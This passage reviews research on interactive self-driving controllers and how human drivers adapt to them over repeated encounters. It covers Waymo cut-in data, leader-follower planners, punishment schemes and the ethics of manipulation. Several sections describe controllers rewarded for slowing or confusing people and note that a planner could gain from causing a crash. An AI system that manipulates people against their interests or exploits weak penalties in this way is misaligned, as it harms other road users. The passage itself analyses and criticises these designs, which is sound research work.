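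Always yielding didn't solve the problem either. The yielding car approached at a slow, steady speed, and several participants couldn't tell whether it would stop. In about a quarter of the drives, it crossed first. Drivers at the Delft merge had also complained about a car that seemed unsure whether to accelerate or stop. In the left-turn study, the long slowdown received most of the negative ratings, mainly from people who had decided to wait. An interactive controller that replans several times a second could also seem indecisive to drivers if its best plan keeps switching between going and waiting.

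The adaptive car let the human go first in 69% of drives when the human had right of way, and in 45% when the car did. Participants rated its behaviour the most familiar, at 8.3 out of 10, compared with 7.4 and 7.3 for the other two. It was also significantly less stressful and more relaxing than either.

This result supports designing a car to respond to the driver, but it doesn't show that such a car is better than a leader-follower controller, which the study didn't include. The two alternatives were extreme, so a moderate car could have looked good next to either. The study also didn't include human-driven cars, so we can't tell whether the adaptive car was as comfortable to meet as a car driven by a person.

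Yang and colleagues also analysed ratings only from the 544 trials in which participants said they had noticed the car. Participants reported missing it in about one trial in eleven, although nobody had distracted them. Of the 56 trials excluded for this reason, 26 involved the yielding car, 18 the car that never yielded and 12 the adaptive one. Excluding them makes sense when studying how an encounter feels, but a safety test has to include people who don't notice the car.

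Stress ratings depend on what people remember and are willing to report, so some researchers measure physical signs as well. Li and colleagues did this with an electroencephalogram (EEG) in their 24-person study of intersections. EEG signals are noisy, so researchers usually average them over many repetitions of the same event. According to Scarì and colleagues, each person met the controller only once under each of three speed limits, which is very little data for judging how an individual driver reacted. The study still shows that an experimenter can collect both stress ratings and EEG data while drivers deal with an interactive controller.

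### How drivers behave around robotaxis

Driverless taxis now provide evidence from real roads, where drivers risk a real crash. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) uses recordings made by Waymo's cars to compare 706 cases in which a human driver moved into the lane ahead of a Waymo car with 3,172 in which one moved in ahead of another human driver. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of Waymo cars and 9.57 metres in front of human drivers. Among encounters at similar speeds, the gaps were 7.51 and 9.25 metres.

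One explanation is that drivers take advantage of a car they expect to give way. Another is that the Waymo car leaves different gaps from those human drivers leave, so people have different opportunities to cut in. Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate these explanations. The difference also reversed for the most dangerous manoeuvres. Gaps under 5 metres made up 9.1% of cut-ins ahead of the Waymo car and 14.4% of those ahead of human drivers.

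Some of the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. The smallest gap during a lane change can't be larger than the gap partway through it, yet in front of the Waymo car the median smallest gap is 12.10 metres and the median gap partway through is 7.58 metres. The median lane change also takes only 0.6 seconds, which is implausibly fast. The definitions or the detection software may be wrong, so designers should check them before following the paper's advice to add a 2-metre buffer.

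The recordings also have limitations. In *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025) studied 7,636 lane changes from the same Waymo dataset. A larger proportion of automated cars than of human drivers fell into the group they labelled cooperative, both when changing lanes and when another vehicle moved in ahead. But they present the study as a demonstration of a method and warn against drawing conclusions about traffic from it because the dataset contains inaccuracies.

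Drivers may also respond to what they believe about automated cars. Chung and colleagues describe field experiments by Zhao and colleagues in which people followed an automated car differently only when they could recognize it as one. In a field test by Soni and colleagues, 18 drivers accepted smaller gaps around an automated car than around a human-driven one. The Delft merging experiment removed this influence by hiding the automation. Waymo's cars are easy to recognize, so drivers' responses to them reflect both how the cars drive and their reputation.

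Interviews give some idea of how these encounters go. In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), a passenger in Wuhan, China, said the car "ends up braking hard all the time" when others change lanes or overtake. One participant in the virtual-reality study by Yang and colleagues recalled meeting Waymo cars at hilly intersections in San Francisco, where both vehicles stopped and waited for up to 30 seconds. These are individual recollections, but they describe opposite problems, since other drivers in Wuhan seemed too willing to go first, while neither vehicle in San Francisco would.

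Crash records cover far more driving but contain little about what other drivers experience. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four American cities, counting only crashes that people would typically report to the police. A low crash rate doesn't show whether other drivers have to brake, wait or look twice around the cars, or have an easier time than they do around people.

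Individual crashes are hard to link to a planning method. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. Half of those 48 happened while the car was standing at a stop sign or traffic light, when it was hardly interacting with other road users. Six happened while the car was yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle, which is closer to the situations studied in this field. But six crashes are too few to show whether the way the car yielded surprised the driver behind.

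We also don't know whether these cars use interactive controllers. Alhuraish and colleagues describe automated cars as conservative and rule-based but don't identify Waymo's planner. WSJ's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reports that Waymo changed its programming to make the cars more assertive. A company could do that by reducing safety margins, training the software on more assertive human driving, or planning around the expectation that others will yield, and all three might look the same from outside. Because of the change, older recordings, such as the dataset behind the cut-in study, which Waymo researchers published in 2021, may not show how drivers treat the cars today.

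Researchers could use the company's logs to measure the controller's effect on ordinary drivers if the logs recorded the plans the software evaluated and the response it predicted for each. They could then pick out encounters in which the car moved ahead because the software predicted that a driver would brake, and check how often, how late and how hard those drivers braked.

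## Testing whether influence lasts over repeated encounters

A driver who brakes the first time a self-driving car cuts in may not brake the tenth time. By then the driver may have learned that the car backs off when nobody makes room, or may change lanes before it arrives. Most of the experiments described so far report averages over a short session, so they can't show this change.

The controllers would not detect a change in drivers' responses either. Sadigh's driver model keeps the same weights, so it always predicts the same response to the same manoeuvre in the same situation. In the merge example with numerical rewards, moving in was worth 3 − 13p to the car, where p is the probability that the driver holds speed, and waiting was worth 1. If 5% of inexperienced drivers hold speed, moving in is worth 2.35. If experience raises that to 20%, moving in is worth 0.4 and the car should wait,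 but a controller with a fixed driver model would keep moving in.

Drivers get plenty of practice interacting with self-driving cars when many of them run the same software. According to *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, Waymo's cars make about 400,000 trips a week in six metropolitan areas, and what a driver learns from one of them probably applies to the rest.

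### Thirty-six encounters with the same controller

Sagheb and colleagues tested whether a leader-follower controller keeps influencing people as they get used to it. Forty-five people took part online, and ten drove in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each participant met the car 12 times on a highway, 12 at an intersection and 12 in a roundabout. The online participants watched an animation of the start of each encounter, then chose from a menu whether to yield or try to pass.

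The car treated every encounter as a new game and was rewarded for slowing the human down. Participants saw a score that rose as they moved along the road and fell if they crashed or drove off it. They first practised without the self-driving car until they consistently reached expert scores, so later gains were unlikely to come just from learning to drive in the simulator.

The table compares each person's last encounter with their first.

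| Setting | Online: choosing to pass | Simulator: progress along the road |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | More often (Z = 4.58, p < 0.001) | Further (t(9) = 2.4, p < 0.05) |
| Intersection | More often (Z = 3.84, p < 0.001) | Further (t(9) = 3.1, p < 0.05) |
| Roundabout | No significant change (Z = 1.16, p = 0.248) | Further (t(9) = 5.6, p < 0.001) |
| All three | More often (Z = 5.80, p < 0.001) | Further (t(29) = 5.95, p < 0.001) |

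The roundabout is an exception only in the online results. The online participants rarely yielded there even at the start, perhaps because they thought they had right of way, so the car had little influence to lose. In the simulator, the roundabout produced the clearest change.

Sagheb and colleagues report that online participants learned to ignore the car's manoeuvres, while those in the simulator learned to anticipate and avoid them. The difference matters for safety because drivers who hold their speed are relying on the car to back off, whereas changing lanes early removes the conflict. The study measured yielding and progress but didn't report collisions, so we can't tell whether the encounters became more dangerous as the car's influence faded.

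### Planning for a driver who learns

Sagheb and colleagues' remedy is to let the driver model change. They describe the driver with two hidden quantities. The first, z, is the driver's current strategy, such as driving defensively. The second, ϕ, is the rule by which the driver changes strategy, such as "slow down when the car merges". In the notation used earlier, with x for the positions and speeds of both cars, the model is:

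```
u_H    = π(x, z)                        what the driver does now
next z = g_short(x, u_R, u_H, z, ϕ)     how the strategy changes
next ϕ = g_long(x, u_R, u_H, ϕ)         how the rule itself changes
```

Suppose the car merges ahead of a driver whose rule is to slow down. The driver becomes more defensive, which is a change in z. After several such merges, the driver may start accelerating to close the gap whenever the car approaches. That is a change in ϕ, which earlier controllers leave out.

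The car can see x but not z or ϕ. The planning problem is therefore a mixed-observability Markov decision process, which is a POMDP in which part of the state is visible. At each step, the controller does the following:

1. It observes both cars and the driver's last action.
2. It updates its belief about the driver's strategy and rule.
3. It simulates possible futures in which its actions change the traffic, the driver's strategy and the driver's rule.
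4. It takes the action with the highest expected reward over this encounter and later ones.

Computing an exact solution is usually infeasible, so Sagheb and colleagues approximate it with POMCPOW, an algorithm that samples possible futures. They also show that earlier controllers solve simplified versions of the same problem.

| Controller | Driver's strategy, z | Rule for changing it, ϕ |
|---|---|---|
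| Leader-follower | The driver knows the car's plan and gives the best response | Left out |
| Learned strategy | The car learns how the strategy changes and uses a single best estimate | Fixed |
| Full method | Hidden, with a probability for each possibility | Hidden and able to change |

The controller with a learned strategy also plans as if everything hidden will become visible at the next step, so it calculates no benefit from probing.

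A simulated driver began as a follower but switched to leading if the car had merged ahead in more than three of the last six encounters. After a crash, the driver went back to following. Over 100 encounters, the full method slowed this driver more than the leader-follower controller did and had fewer collisions. However, the test was circular because the controller modeled ϕ as a choice between leading and following, the same two behaviors the simulated driver switched between.

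A long-term planner could also gain from causing a crash if its crash penalty is too small, because a crash makes the simulated driver defensive again. That didn't happen here, but the risk is another reason to run a separate safety controller.

### Twenty drivers and three controllers

Sagheb and colleagues then compared the full method with the leader-follower controller and with a version of that controller that added random noise to its actions to make the car harder to anticipate. All three had the same reward for slowing the human. Twenty people met each controller 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection, for a total of 180 trials per person.

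On both roads, participants made less progress with the full method than with either alternative (p < 0.001). They also had fewer collisions at the intersection when the car used the full method (p < 0.001), but on the highway, collisions were about as frequent as with the noisy car (p = 0.87).

Participants rated the full method's car as harder to predict than the leader-follower car (p < 0.05) or the noisy one (p < 0.001). They also felt they had changed their driving more in response to it.

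These tests show that the full method slowed people more on average, but not that its influence lasted. A car that slowed people a great deal at first and much less later could still have the largest average effect over 30 encounters. Testing whether the influence lasted would require comparing how much each car's effect changed between early and late encounters. Sagheb and colleagues support their claim of lasting influence with example drives, in which the full method's car still crossed the intersection first at the end.

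The analysis also treats the 600 encounters with each controller on each road as if they came from 600 different people. The paper names the solver but doesn't list the possible rules for driver behavior that the car considered in this study, so anyone who wants to repeat it will need the published code.

### Whether influence would fade in ordinary traffic

The rewards in these driving studies put the car and the human in almost complete opposition. With v_H as the human's speed, they were:

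```
r_R = −v_H − 10 · (collision)
r_H =  v_H − 100 · (collision) − 10 · (off the road)
```

The paper's printed formula applies the last penalty on the road, which contradicts the paper's description of the score, so anyone reusing the formula would need to correct it. The speed terms cancel when we add the two rewards, so the car lost whatever the driver gained by learning, apart from the penalties for crashes and leaving the road.

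The car also had no destination of its own, so it stayed in the way even when people let it go first. People who earn points for progress will look for a way past a car that keeps blocking them. In an ordinary merge, the driver loses a little time and the car drives on, so the driver has much less reason to learn a countermove. The car's influence may therefore have faded faster in these studies than it would on a road.

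In another study by Sagheb and colleagues, the person's and the robot's aims were less opposed. Eleven people repeatedly walked across a room while a drone flew across their path, and the drone was rewarded for getting across quickly, not for slowing the person. When the leader-follower drone failed to make someone wait, it had to reverse. It reversed for longer in the last eight crossings than in the first eight, but the difference wasn't significant. The reported p-value of 0.09 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives about 0.18. The result fits the idea that influence fades less when people have less to gain by resisting, though a study of 11 people could easily miss a moderate decline.

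### Why an unpredictable car can keep its influence

The drone study included a second drone that deliberately kept people guessing. Its reward had an extra term:

```
R_R = λ · H(person's belief about the drone's aims) + ordinary reward
```

This is the reverse of probing, because the drone benefits from making the person less certain about it. In practice, it switched at random between giving way early and giving way only when the person was very close. Over 25 crossings, it spent significantly less time reversing than the leader-follower drone. Some of that gain may have come from giving way later. A third drone that always waited until the person was close would have separated the effect of unpredictability from the effect of the delay.

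The merge shows when unpredictability helps. Suppose the driver believes the car will move in with probability q. Holding speed is then worth 3 − 13q to the driver and braking is worth q, so the driver should brake if q is above 3/14, or about 21%. If the car moved in on 25% of encounters, with no pattern the driver could spot, it could make the driver brake every time.

That would be ideal for a car whose goal is to slow the human. But a car trying to merge would get 3 in a quarter of encounters and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.75. It would do better by always waiting, which is worth 1, and better still if the driver were certain it would merge. So a car has little reason to be unpredictable in ordinary merging, as long as the driver responds.

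The exception is a driver who has learned that the car always backs off to avoid a crash. A driver who knows exactly when the car will back off can push it to that point every time, but uncertainty about that point makes pushing riskier. This may explain why the noisy car did worse than the full method, since drivers can still tell whether a car will give way when its steering is slightly random.

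However, unpredictability has drawbacks. Participants in the Delft study by Scarì and colleagues felt less safe around an automated car that some of them found hard to predict. Unpredictability also undermines the leader-follower method, which assumes the driver can tell what the car is about to do.

### What drivers learn on real roads

If people learn to exploit cautious cars, drivers who have never met one should behave normally around it. Jenness, Benedick and colleagues (2026) found roughly this in *Conventional Vehicle Driver and Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Interactions*, a report for the American road safety regulator. In 2019, they drove a Cadillac on Maryland highways, sometimes with "self-driving" signs and sometimes without, and always with a person supervising it.

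When the car had signs, passing drivers looked at it for longer, seemed surprised more often and took longer to get past. Close cut-ins and tailgating didn't change significantly. Jenness and colleagues warn that drivers may behave differently once such cars become familiar, so these results are best read as describing first encounters.

Drivers in cities with Waymo cars have had more practice with self-driving cars. Alhuraish and colleagues found that people cut in closer to Waymo cars than to human-driven ones. They suggest this could happen even if nobody is exploiting the cars, because drivers may have learned, correctly, that a Waymo car brakes reliably, so a shorter gap carries no more risk than before.

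Alhuraish and colleagues cite speed as evidence of exploitation. Vehicles cutting in were typically 6.9 km/h faster than the Waymo car behind them, compared with 3.8 km/h faster when the car behind had a human driver. But a faster vehicle pulls away from the one behind it, which makes a short gap safer, so the difference in speed could explain the shorter gaps without any exploitation.

Some drivers say they take advantage of self-driving cars. In InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It's Not Just Her*, a driver describes going first at stop signs without having right of way, because the Waymo is sure to stop. This shows that the behaviour occurs, but not how common it is.

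Chung and colleagues' results are more hopeful. They used recorded lane changes to estimate what each vehicle gains by cooperating or not, then simulated repeated encounters. Cooperation rose over time whatever the share of automated cars. Few lane changes were social dilemmas, in which cooperation benefits everyone but each party is tempted not to cooperate. About 4% were social dilemmas for the vehicle changing lanes, and 11% for the one behind it. If these estimates are right, most lane changes give drivers less reason to resist than Sagheb and colleagues' experiments did. But the study only simulated the rise in cooperation and did not follow real drivers as they gained experience.

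Following real drivers would require data on how people's behaviour around automated cars changes as those cars become more common, but Rahmani and colleagues report that no large dataset tracks this. They also found few simulation methods in which human drivers and automated cars adapt to each other.

Changing the controller can also make its driver model outdated. In one of the virtual-reality scenarios that *Response Maps* analyses, people who let the car cross first tended to brake when a yielding or adaptive car was close. With the car that never yielded, they accelerated, apparently expecting it to be out of the way soon. A model learned from people's responses to a cautious car may therefore be wrong as soon as the company makes the car more assertive.

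### Deterring drivers who exploit cautious cars

A car that always gives way may encourage people to push in front of it. In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019) tested whether a car could discourage this by making it unprofitable. In their online game, a participant and a self-driving car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends, and the car that started closer had right of way. Participants played 20 rounds and earned 13 cents per round, minus one cent for every two seconds they took.

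In the control group, the self-driving car followed the right-of-way rule but reversed off the bridge if the human drove onto it. In the other group, a human who forced it back faced a punishment in the next round. The car crossed first and blocked the bridge for 18 seconds, which held the human's pay to at most 2 cents. If the human then respected right of way, the car went back to cooperating. Formally, the punishment is the plan that maximizes

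```
car's reward, subject to: human's reward ≤ θ
```

when the human gives a best response. The limit θ lets the designers choose how severe the punishment is, and the car loses no more of its own reward than it has to.

About 15% of participants in each group never forced the car back. Among those who did, all 16 in the control group did it more than once, compared with 17 of the 31 in the punishment group (p = 0.0016). Control participants were generally aware that they were driving unfairly, since only 32% described their own driving as fair, compared with 73% in the punishment group.

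The experiment is good evidence that people who are paid to exploit a car that always backs down will do so when nobody can get hurt. It is weaker evidence that punishing drivers would work on real roads. The car also honked when a participant forced it back and throughout each punishment round, so the study can't separate the effect of the horn from that of the delay. On a real bridge, the delay would also punish everyone waiting behind. And the car would have to recognize the same driver at the next encounter, which in practice means keeping records of people's driving.

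*Anti-bullying Adaptive Cruise Control* (Hu, Lian and colleagues, 2024) proposes a leader-follower controller meant to deter other drivers within a single encounter. When a driver tries to cut in very close, the controller estimates that driver's style from recent motion. The car speeds up and closes the gap if the driver seems hesitant, and gives way if the driver seems aggressive. In simulation, this improved a safety measure by up to 79.8% over ordinary adaptive cruise control.

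This design could fail over repeated encounters because it yields to aggressive drivers, the ones it most needs to deter. Drivers who learn this have a reason to drive aggressively, while hesitant drivers lose the gap. Cooper and colleagues' car avoids this problem by responding to whether the driver broke a rule, but it responds only afterward.

Another option is to make cars more assertive in general, as Waymo has done. Chris Ludwick, a senior director at the company, told The Wall Street Journal that cars become disruptive when they are too passive. Greater assertiveness gives drivers less to exploit and doesn't require tracking anyone, but it affects considerate drivers as much as pushy ones.

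### Whether lasting influence is acceptable

Sagheb and colleagues argue that a car can't avoid influencing people. If it repeatedly cuts in, drivers may become defensive or aggressive, and if it always yields, they may learn to push past. On this view, designers should plan for these long-term effects because they occur even when ignored. Influence can also help people, for instance when a car gets a speeding driver to slow down.

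The reward in their experiments doesn't match that aim, however. It increases as the human slows, even below a safe speed, and keeps increasing if the human stops or reverses. A car meant to prevent speeding could instead use

```
−max(0, v_H − v_limit)
```

in place of −v_H, so that it gains nothing by slowing a driver who is already within the limit.

The opposing worry is manipulation. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), which is about robots that adapt to their users, distinguishes manipulation from supportive influence by whose interests the influence serves. Researchers therefore have to measure how much a robot changes someone's behaviour and also compare that change with the person's own goals. The paper treats manipulation as intentional when designers build an aim such as compliance into the system. It considers the risk of manipulation greatest when people interact with the robot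 over a long period.

By that standard, the car in Sagheb and colleagues' driving studies was manipulative, since participants wanted to make progress and the car's goal was to stop them. This design was a reasonable way to test whether influence lasts, but it would be hard to justify on a real road. Other drivers also have a stronger complaint than a robot's users, because they didn't choose the car and may not realize it is planning around them.

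Human drivers also influence each other without asking, so the objection can't be to influence alone. A method that works by keeping drivers uncertain about what the car is trying to do is more troubling. A car that moves over early and visibly also makes another driver brake, but that driver can see what the car is doing and decide how to respond. Researchers could test whether a controller relies on this uncertainty by explaining the controller to half the participants. If the effect disappears for those who understand it, the controller depends on people not understanding it.

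Right of way can help decide when a car should insist. Zhou, Woodman and Su (2026) found that drivers prefer an automated car to be assertive when it has right of way, and defensive when they have priority or when priority is unclear. Cooper and colleagues' punishment follows a similar principle. But in their bridge game, the best plan for a pure leader is to cross first every time, even when the human has right of way, so a leader-follower controller can push drivers into giving up their right of way if its reward leaves out priority.

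This is awkward for merging, the standard example in this field, because a car joining a motorway usually has to give way. The courtesy term would reduce the harm by penalizing the car for delaying the other driver. But it counts only the delay in the current encounter, so it would not account for a driver who learns from repeated merges to close every gap, including gaps that human drivers need.
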